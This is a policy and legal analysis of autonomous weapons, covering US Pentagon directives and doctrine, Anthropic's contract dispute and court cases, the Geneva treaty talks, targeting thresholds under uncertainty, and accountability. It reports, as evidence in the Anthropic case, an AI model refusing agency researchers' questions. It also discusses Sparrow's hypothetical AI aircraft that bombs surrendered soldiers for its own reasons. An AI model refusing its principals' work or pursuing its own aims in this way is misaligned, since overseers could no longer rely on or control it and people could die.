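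The directive sets no numerical standard for any of these checks, though it makes the research under secretary responsible for priorities that include establishing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Officials therefore weigh H, the harm of a wrongful attack, against B, the harm of holding back, separately for each weapon, and they do not have to publish the result.

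The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need if one of the officials responsible for it requests a waiver. Designers would still have to provide for human judgement, but the three officials would not have checked that they did.

### A new doctrine and a missed deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV carried its report in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting says current systems have a human in the loop, meaning that a person initiates actions. It envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop instead. The chapter adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

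The passages Bloomberg quotes do not define what counts as an action. A supervisor can easily correct software that points a satellite at a new place by itself, but has only seconds to notice a mistake if the software launches a missile. The same document warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. Doctrine does not override the directive, so an attack weapon that chose its own targets would still need both senior reviews.

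A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Patriot and Phalanx can select and strike targets on their own in their automatic modes, so the statement is accurate only if these older systems, which follow fixed rules, do not count as AI.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September at the latest, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. By late November there was no public report of a new directive, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The Pentagon may have replaced it without public notice, since the April doctrine stayed unknown to the public for about two months.

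Approvals have become faster for weapons that shoot down drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reprints a release from the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Lawyers should generally complete their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. An official who refuses a request must send a task force the reason in writing. The release mentions no similar duty for an official who approves one. The rules on how forces use these weapons have not changed, but officials have an incentive to approve requests, like a reviewer whose superiors punish only missed targets.

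### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for all the services, as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Hegseth's memorandum starts a process meant to create the command by 1 October 2027. The president can establish it under existing law but must notify Congress within 60 days, and the Senate must confirm its commander. The special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need new legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with more limited purchasing powers, but it is not clear whether the final defence bill will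 include it.

A small Pentagon office coordinates investment in autonomous systems and is trying out a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding. On 1 October the acting Army secretary ordered the Army to speed up work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems so that units receive them by the 2028 fiscal year.

Neither order changes the directive. But if many of these systems select their own targets, the same few officials will have to review many more weapons, each of them twice. Without a larger staff, they would have to spend less time on each weapon or let the queue grow, and the orders for speed make a long queue unlikely.

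### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon also had a dispute with one of its suppliers over fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that its technology would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force.

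Anthropic did not object to military work in general. NDTV reports that the Pentagon had Claude on its classified networks and used it in the operations against Iran. Anthropic's conditions would have kept Claude out of a drone that searches for its own targets, but they did not rule out using it to prepare information for a person who then approves a strike, even if that person looks at the information only briefly.

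The negotiations failed, and on 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The designations barred contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The courts ruled in opposite ways, mainly because they read the two laws as requiring the government to prove different things.

| | Federal court in San Francisco, August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
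|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10 of the US Code, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Finding | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views | The Pentagon's concern about reliability was reasonable |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, by two judges to one |

President Trump had also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth had forbidden military contractors to deal with it at all. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked both orders, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

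*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, summarises the Washington court's reasoning. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The judges asked only whether this fear was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

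Anthropic and the Pentagon meant different things by reliability. Anthropic worried that a model would attack the wrong target, and the Pentagon worried that a model would stop working when a commander needed it. The court had to decide only on the Pentagon's concern, so its ruling is not evidence that Claude or any other model is fit to choose targets. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces its own limits on use is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

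On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that he skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

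The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the government. These cases show that the court is willing to step in, but not how often it refuses. For now, the Washington designation stands, unlike the San Francisco one.

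OpenAI accepted the wording that Anthropic had refused. It reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at about the time of the dispute and published part of it. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval of each strike, this clause forbids less than Anthropic's would have. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, which may limit autonomous weapons more in practice, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot reach a model in a data centre.

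### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these principles, the law of war applies fully to autonomous weapons, people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine, and states should check whether new weapons are lawful. The United States and Russia could both accept the principles, which ban no weapon and do not specify how much control a person must have. A group of government experts then drafted elements of a possible agreement for the convention's 2026 review conference, but did not settle whether it would be binding.

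Pressure for a binding treaty also grew outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and any later agreement under the CCW would need the consent of all 128 members.

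The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the first day. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that members start negotiating a binding treaty. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments.

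The members reached a compromise early on 21 November, after talking all night. The table compares it with what the seven states had wanted, and is based on Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) and A News.

| | Proposal of the seven states | Mandate that the conference adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate a treaty | "To elaborate by consensus" an instrument |
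| Legal force | Binding | Undecided, with the experts to recommend whether it should be a binding protocol |
| Time | One year | Two years |

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. Campaigner Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

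As Nakamitsu says, the mandate allows a binding result. But the experts need consensus on both the content and the legal form, so the United States, Russia or Israel could block a treaty in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The conference's main gain is the word "instrument", which commits members to working on a text.

Published counts of support for a treaty differ because they measure different things. Khaama Press reports that about 100 states wanted binding rules fairly soon. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against. The 163 states in the First Committee voted for a resolution that imposes no obligations on them. The CCW has 128 members, including the three main opponents, so at least five of the campaign's 130 supporters must be outside it.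 These states cannot vote on a decision in Geneva, but they can vote in the General Assembly.

Supporters could therefore write a treaty among themselves outside the CCW. Supporters of a landmine ban did this after CCW members agreed in 1996 only to restrict the mines. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia, China and Israel did not. The same may happen with autonomous weapons, and a treaty without the main producers would not directly restrain them. It could still stop many other countries from buying the weapons, and it would matter a good deal if Ukraine joined. According to Bot Mutiny, citing The Guardian, Ukraine was among the European and NATO-aligned states that appear to have been open to a binding protocol.

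### What each proposal would forbid

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Another proposal, the two-tier approach, would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use in line with the law of war and regulate all others. Opponents of a treaty say the existing law of war is enough because it already binds whoever launches a weapon, whatever software it uses.

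| Clause | ICRC | Two-tier approach | Existing law is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable weapons | Banned | Banned if nobody can use them lawfully | Already unlawful if users cannot direct them at lawful targets |
| Weapons that target people | Banned | Usually allowed, with controls | Allowed if the user can tell soldiers from civilians |
| Other autonomous weapons | Limits on targets, area, time and scale, with human supervision | Similar limits, with the details in dispute | Left to commanders and national legal reviews |
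| Form | Binding treaty | Usually a binding protocol | No new treaty |

The upper tier of the two-tier approach adds little to existing law, which already prohibits weapons that nobody can use lawfully. It would add a shared list, making it harder for a government to argue that a particular weapon is acceptable. The lower tier could change more. A limit of, say, one hour and ten square kilometres would prevent a crew from sending a drone to search a province overnight, while existing law requires only that the commander take feasible precautions.

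A ban on unpredictable systems is hard to apply because the same weapon can be predictable in one place but not in another. Shaya's radar network would have been fairly safe to use where it had been trained but reckless to use elsewhere. According to Edwards, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, proposes banning systems whose functioning and effects people cannot adequately "understand, predict or control", which has the same problem. Negotiators could address this by regulating uses as well as weapons, for example by requiring an army to test a classifier in the conditions where the army plans to use it. The American directive already requires realistic testing, though nobody outside the government can check the results.

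The ban on targeting people is easier to state, but whether a drone complies can depend on what it is set to search for. The Ukrainian ZIR module recognises infantry, trucks and tanks, so under the ICRC's rule a drone that carries it would be illegal when it searches for infantry and legal when it searches for trucks, even though a strike on a truck can also kill the driver. Türk's version covers weapons that target people "by design or in practice", which might include some attacks on vehicles, but a rule that broad could also cover nearly every anti-tank weapon.

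The evidence on classification gives supporters of the ban a strong practical argument. A radar or a tank is a military object because of what it is, and a sensor can sometimes recognise it. But whether a person is a lawful target can depend on what they are doing, such as whether they are trying to surrender, and a better camera doesn't settle that. Opponents argue that soldiers also make this judgement badly, but no published test shows that a machine does better.

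Every proposal is hard to enforce. A drone that chose its own target looks the same in its final dive as one flown by a pilot, so a state accused of breaking the treaty could claim that a pilot was in control. Requiring armies to keep flight logs and software settings would help investigators only if armies also had to hand them over. Opponents can fairly argue that a ban on a software mode is harder to verify than a ban on mines. But the existing law of war has the same difficulty, since investigators need the same records to judge whether a commander took proper care.

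### Britain and China

Britain's policy, published in 2022, does not rule out AI in weapons but requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in those that identify, select and attack targets. That phrase is as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels". In 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Britain has also argued in the past that existing law is sufficient. If Bot Mutiny's reference to European and NATO states includes Britain, the British position had softened by November 2026.

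China has supported a ban in principle for years, and the same account lists it among the states open to a protocol. The effect of either would depend on how the weapons are defined. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China described them by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control at any point in the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill regardless of conditions and targets, and learn and extend their abilities beyond what people expect.

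Hardly any weapon has all five features in China's 2018 definition. A Harpy attacks only radars and does not learn in flight. A drone that searches a road for trucks follows limits that a person set on the area and the kind of target. A treaty with this definition could therefore win the support of every major military power and leave each of them free to use both weapons.

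## Doubt, probability and responsibility

Until states agree on a treaty about autonomous weapons, the general law of war determines whether a weapon may fire because a score passed a threshold. The central text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with 174 member states. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds every state. These rules bear most directly on firing under uncertainty:

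- Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt". Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places that civilians normally use, such as homes and schools.
- Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military.
- Under the rule of proportionality, in Articles 51 and 57, they may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

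The treaty sets no numerical threshold for doubt. The delegates who negotiated it from 1974 to 1977 rejected an amendment from Belgium and Britain that would have lifted the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to think a person was about to commit a hostile act. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) conclude in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that the delegates left the meaning of "doubt" unsettled.

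### How much doubt forbids an attack

States have since interpreted the word in different ways. The first three rows of the table follow *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*, an article by the legal scholar Adil Haque in Just Security.

| Whose reading | Doubt that forbids an attack | Does it vary with the circumstances? |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Any uncertainty | No |
| Britain and France | Substantial doubt after weighing the available information | Yes, because commanders may still protect their troops or military position |
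| International Committee of the Red Cross | Anything from slight to grave doubt | Yes, with the value of the target and the harm of a mistake |
| United States, since 2023 | Available information does not indicate a military target | Yes, and commanders must judge in good faith |

Haque tests these readings on a 2015 air strike in Mosul, in which the American-led coalition destroyed the homes of the Razzo family and killed four people. The coalition had 95 minutes of drone video, in which unarmed men opened a gate for vehicles. In its report, the coalition treated this as a sign that Islamic State was controlling access to the site. Haque objects that the scene fitted a family home equally well, and that verification requires evidence that does not fit a civilian target. A scene that is equally likely at a home and at a headquarters does not change the odds, so an analyst who gave the houses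 a 10 per cent chance of being military before watching should have given them the same chance afterwards.

The same holds for a classifier's score, which helps to verify a target only if civilian objects rarely score as high.

Haque and Michael Schmitt, who teaches at West Point, both accept that commanders may attack despite some doubt, and that a more valuable target justifies accepting more of it. They disagree about what limits this trade. Schmitt and Schauss express their view as an inequality. In simplified symbols, let p be the probability that the target is what the attacker thinks it is, V the value of the effect the attacker wants, n the degree to which hitting the target would bring about that effect, and H the harm of hitting a civilian by mistake. If the strike is equally likely to kill either way, the attack is justified when:

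p × n × V > (1 − p) × H

This rearranges to p > H / (H + nV), the harm-minimising threshold from earlier in the report with nV in place of B. If n is 1 and the death of an enemy commander is worth nine times the harm of killing a civilian, the attack is justified at any probability above 10 per cent. If the death of an ordinary fighter is worth only a ninth of that harm, the probability must be above 90 per cent.

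Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects any pure balancing approach because it would sometimes let soldiers intentionally kill someone who is almost certainly a civilian. He argues that an attacker must at least reasonably believe, on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence, that the target is a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required depends on the harm that could result from wrongly attacking or wrongly holding fire. He gives extra weight to the harm of killing because he holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. For example, a soldier needs much more certainty to shoot three armed men who threaten nobody at the moment than to shoot three who seem about to attack a large group.

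The two positions may be closer in practice. Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their formula mechanically and rule out attacks based on speculation. In *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023), Schmitt recalls that he and two colleagues urged the Pentagon in 2016 to presume civilian status wherever most of the evidence points that way. An officer who followed that advice would not attack a target that was only 10 per cent likely to be lawful, even if the formula allowed it.

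Haque's minimum is hard to apply to automatic weapons because it depends on belief, and software has no beliefs. The commander would have to form the belief before launch, about objects nobody has yet seen. *Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replaces belief with a preponderance of the evidence, so the target must be more likely than not a combatant. An army could build that test into a weapon, although a minimum of just over 50 per cent would permit nearly one mistaken attack for every correct one.

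### Standards in words

No state appears to publish a number for how much doubt is acceptable in an attack. Armies use phrases such as "reasonable certainty", and in 2013 the United States adopted "near certainty" as a policy for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt argues that the acceptable doubt changes with the urgency, the target and the risk to civilians, so any single figure would be wrong for most attacks. He and Schauss add that nobody can express the value of an attack's effects precisely.

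There is probably a political reason too. A government that published a threshold of 90 per cent would be admitting that it might accept one wrong target in ten. Words are also easier to reinterpret than numbers. Modirzadeh (2025) describes a movement among military lawyers to narrow the reading of the law so that it does not unduly restrict commanders in a large-scale war. "Reasonable certainty" could come to permit more doubt without anyone changing the text, whereas lowering a published threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 would be visible.

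An army that fields a weapon with an automatic trigger has chosen a number anyway, even if its manuals use only words.

### The argument for a stated threshold

The case for letting such a weapon fire has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The law allows attacks despite some doubt, and soldiers already act on uncertain beliefs.
2. Outsiders can examine a stated threshold more easily than a soldier's private judgement.
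3. A machine that applies the threshold may make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.
4. An army may therefore let a weapon fire when the probability that the target is lawful exceeds a suitable stated threshold.

Few people dispute that soldiers face uncertainty. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 battle in Afghanistan in which radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all placed the enemy in the same location. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two American Rangers. He thinks software might have flagged a contradiction between the reports, but he opposes letting it decide whether to fire.

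Testers can check whether a classifier's scores are calibrated, which they can't do with a soldier's sense that a target was reasonable. But to do this they need to know what the weapon hit, and armies rarely release that information.

A system's stated accuracy can also leave out how often it mistakes civilian objects for targets. In Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, describes a hypothetical drone that identifies armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but also mistakes one in ten school buses for armoured vehicles. On a road with ten school buses for each armoured vehicle, about half of its targets would be buses.

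Trumbull suggests flying the drone at night, keeping it 500 feet away from schools and fitting a smaller warhead. Night flights and exclusion zones reduce the number of buses the drone encounters and the chance that children are aboard, without improving the classifier. They work as long as civilians keep to their usual habits, but in a war, a school bus on the road at night may be evacuating a village. A smaller warhead would protect bystanders but not the passengers of a bus that the drone strikes.

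Much of the argument that machines may make fewer mistakes comes from the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. He argues that a robot does not panic or seek revenge, and that because it has no life to protect, it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target. The last point also matters in law, because Britain and France let commanders act despite substantial doubt to protect their troops. That justification weakens when only a drone is at risk, unless the target threatens soldiers elsewhere.

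Human error is common. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents of civilian casualties, which attributed the vast majority to human mistakes, even in campaigns where lawyers and officials reviewed every strike. But the analysis did not test a machine on the same targets. A machine would also make some of the same mistakes, for example if an analyst gave it the wrong search area. Arkin's claim is therefore plausible for some tasks but unproven for weapons that choose targets among civilians.

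### What a score leaves out

A classifier's probability may be perfectly calibrated and still not measure whether a target is lawful. The classifier estimates whether an object belongs to a category, such as "soldier", but a soldier who surrenders is no longer a lawful target. If 99 per cent of the people a weapon identifies as soldiers really are soldiers, and 5 per cent of those soldiers are trying to surrender, the score would still be 0.99, but the chance that a given target is lawful would be about 94 per cent.

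The same problem arises with civilians who take part in fighting, whom attackers may target only while they do so, and with buildings that are military only because of their current use. Ramos, who writes that AI computes but does not judge, gives the example of a child crouching by a road who might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb.

Supporters can reply that armies could restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and add software that recognises a white flag. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. This reply is strong where it applies, but supporters who make it give up the general claim that a high enough score is sufficient, because they rely largely on limits on place and target. Someone still has to judge proportionality, and Trumbull points out that a commander who sends a drone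 to search 100 square miles for 24 hours may not know whether it will hit a tank in an empty field or in a city street.

A related objection is that nobody judges the individual case. Article 50 concerns doubt about "a person", while a threshold set at headquarters applies to everyone the weapon encounters. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) considers a soldier who has good evidence that someone is a civilian but still wonders whether there is a rifle under the person's jacket. A cautious soldier may then look for more evidence, but a weapon will do so only if its designers foresaw that kind of doubt.

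One reply is that soldiers often don't weigh individual cases either. An artillery crew seldom sees the people it kills, and the Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name checked little more than the target's sex. Heller (2023), a professor of international law, cites human cognitive biases to argue against the view that lawful targeting requires human understanding. These examples show that a human decision doesn't guarantee judgement. Removing the human can still do harm, because a soldier with time and a clear view can notice a reason to stop that no designer thought of.

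Others object that killing by algorithm offends human dignity, even if the weapon never hits a civilian. *Robots and Respect* (2016), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that using these weapons fails to show the respect that combatants owe their enemies, or may even show disrespect. A reply in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), argues that autonomous weapons are no different in this respect from weapons that armies already accept. It is hard to see why killing a soldier with a shell fired from 20 kilometres away shows more respect than killing one with a drone that uses a classifier.

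Another version holds that a machine cannot act for the right reasons because nobody can reduce moral reasoning to rules. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this argument, which it attributes to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser, and argues that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Accuracy cannot settle whether being killed by a machine violates human dignity. If a weapon halved civilian deaths, someone who held that killing by machine is always wrong would have to say whether rejecting the weapon justified the extra deaths, while someone who cared only about outcomes would have to accept it even if the people it killed would find that way of dying degrading.

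### Who answers for a wrong target

Suppose that an army's headquarters uses summer tests to set an attack threshold of 0.90 for the classifier in its search drones. In January a captain sends a drone to look for military trucks on a supply road, while a sergeant watches the video and can call off an attack. The classifier gives a farmer's snow-covered van a score of 0.93. The sergeant has four seconds to intervene but does nothing, and the drone kills the farmer, although nobody has disobeyed an order.

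In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be responsible for such a death. He imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own. He argues that an agent's responsibility increases with its autonomy. The more the decision is the machine's own, the less fair it is to blame the programmer or the officer who launched it, and punishing a machine makes little sense. Since Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death, he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. Others have called this problem the "responsibility gap".

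The farmer's death does not fit this argument well, because the drone's software compared a score with a threshold that officers had chosen and had no reasons of its own. Sparrow writes that weapons which merely act without immediate human control raise no new ethical questions. The gap in responsibility would arise only with machines that form and revise their own aims. He expects the pressure for speed to push armies toward such machines.

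Some philosophers reply to Sparrow that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a machine does. The farmer's family could then hold someone to account. But a general who knew nothing about how the classifier behaved in snow would be accepting blame for a risk she could not judge.

In practice, the sergeant may get the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and in Elish's account a human operator can absorb the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. An inquiry into the farmer's death would find that the sergeant had a button and did not press it. The Army board that wanted to reprimand an officer after the second Patriot shootdown in 2003 reasoned in much the same way.

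Ramos, by contrast, had weighed the reports and given the order, so his statement to his commander that it was his responsibility matched the control he had. Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. A sergeant who had a clear picture and a full minute, but was looking at a phone, would deserve blame. An inquiry can tell these situations apart by testing how often trained operators stop a mistaken attack when given the same picture and the same four seconds.

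Many lawyers reply that no gap exists because commanders and states remain answerable. Trumbull stresses that legal duties apply to people, who cannot delegate them to a machine. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites Articles 86 and 87 of Protocol I on commanders' duties and failures to act, but these articles chiefly concern breaches by subordinates, and a drone is not a subordinate in that sense. Article 57 is more useful because it binds anyone who plans or decides on an attack, and that could well include the officers who chose the threshold. Article 91 also makes a state responsible for what members of its armed forces do.

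How far this helps the farmer's family depends on what headquarters knew:

- If its tests had shown that the classifier fails in snow and it kept the threshold anyway, it ignored a feasible precaution, and the responsible officers might face prosecution.
- If nobody had tested the classifier in snow, the question is whether such tests were feasible. In an army that expects to fight in winter, they normally would be.
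- If tests in snow had shown that 95 per cent of attacks would be correct, and headquarters accepted that figure, it could expect about ten mistaken attacks in every 200.

The last situation is the most troubling. Headquarters did not intend to kill this farmer, but it could foresee roughly how many people like him would die. A court might find each attack reasonable. Nobody would then have committed a crime, and the state may owe no compensation. The ordinary proportionality assessment might not count these deaths, because commanders usually apply it to bystanders near a real target. Haque criticises the 2015 American law of war manual because its guidance on risks to civilians dealt with harm near military targets and overlooked the risk of choosing the wrong target.

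### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often answer these worries with a demand for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define it by two necessary conditions:

- Under the tracking condition, the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
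- Under the tracing condition, it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation.

They draw on a theory of moral responsibility in which control means more than causing something to happen. A person in the loop may still lack control, for example if their job is to press a button whenever a light comes on, or if they do not understand what the system can do. They also argue that blaming people who, like the sergeant, lacked the necessary knowledge and opportunity would be unfair and hard to enforce in court.

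The table applies the two conditions to a ship's gun in automatic mode and to the drone that searched the farmer's road.

| | Supervised ship's gun | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking the facts | Responds to speed and heading, which separate missiles from most other objects at sea | Responds to appearance, which snow, camouflage or a new angle can change |
| Tracking moral reasons | The crew can hold fire when friendly aircraft are near, if they recognise the danger in time | Does not respond to surrender or to a bus beside the target unless designers built in a check |
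| Tracing | A trained captain, who can see the situation, switches on the automatic mode | The people who understand the road may not be the ones who understand the classifier |
| Likely result | Passes on an empty sea, doubtful near friendly aircraft | May pass on a road that civilians have left, fails in mixed traffic |

The gun can pass even though the sailor supervising it has only seconds to intervene, because much of the control comes from the captain's informed decision to switch it on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that other scholars disagree about whether advance decisions are enough. Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can preserve human control, while O'Connell and Asaro insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. By that standard the gun would fail too, as would most missile defences.

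Tracking is also a matter of degree. An artillery shell cannot respond to a white flag once fired, so a strict reading would rule out weapons that nearly every army considers lawful. A more workable reading depends on how much could change over the time and distance in which the weapon acts. A shell lands within a minute or two, whereas a drone that searches for an hour may meet people who were nowhere near the road at launch.

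In the farmer's case, tracing fails for a practical reason. Headquarters had the test results but did not know that it was snowing. The captain could see the snow but had never seen the results, so neither could judge the risk. Headquarters could fix this by sending every crew a list of the conditions in which it had tested the classifier, and by giving the captain the authority to raise the threshold or ground the drone.
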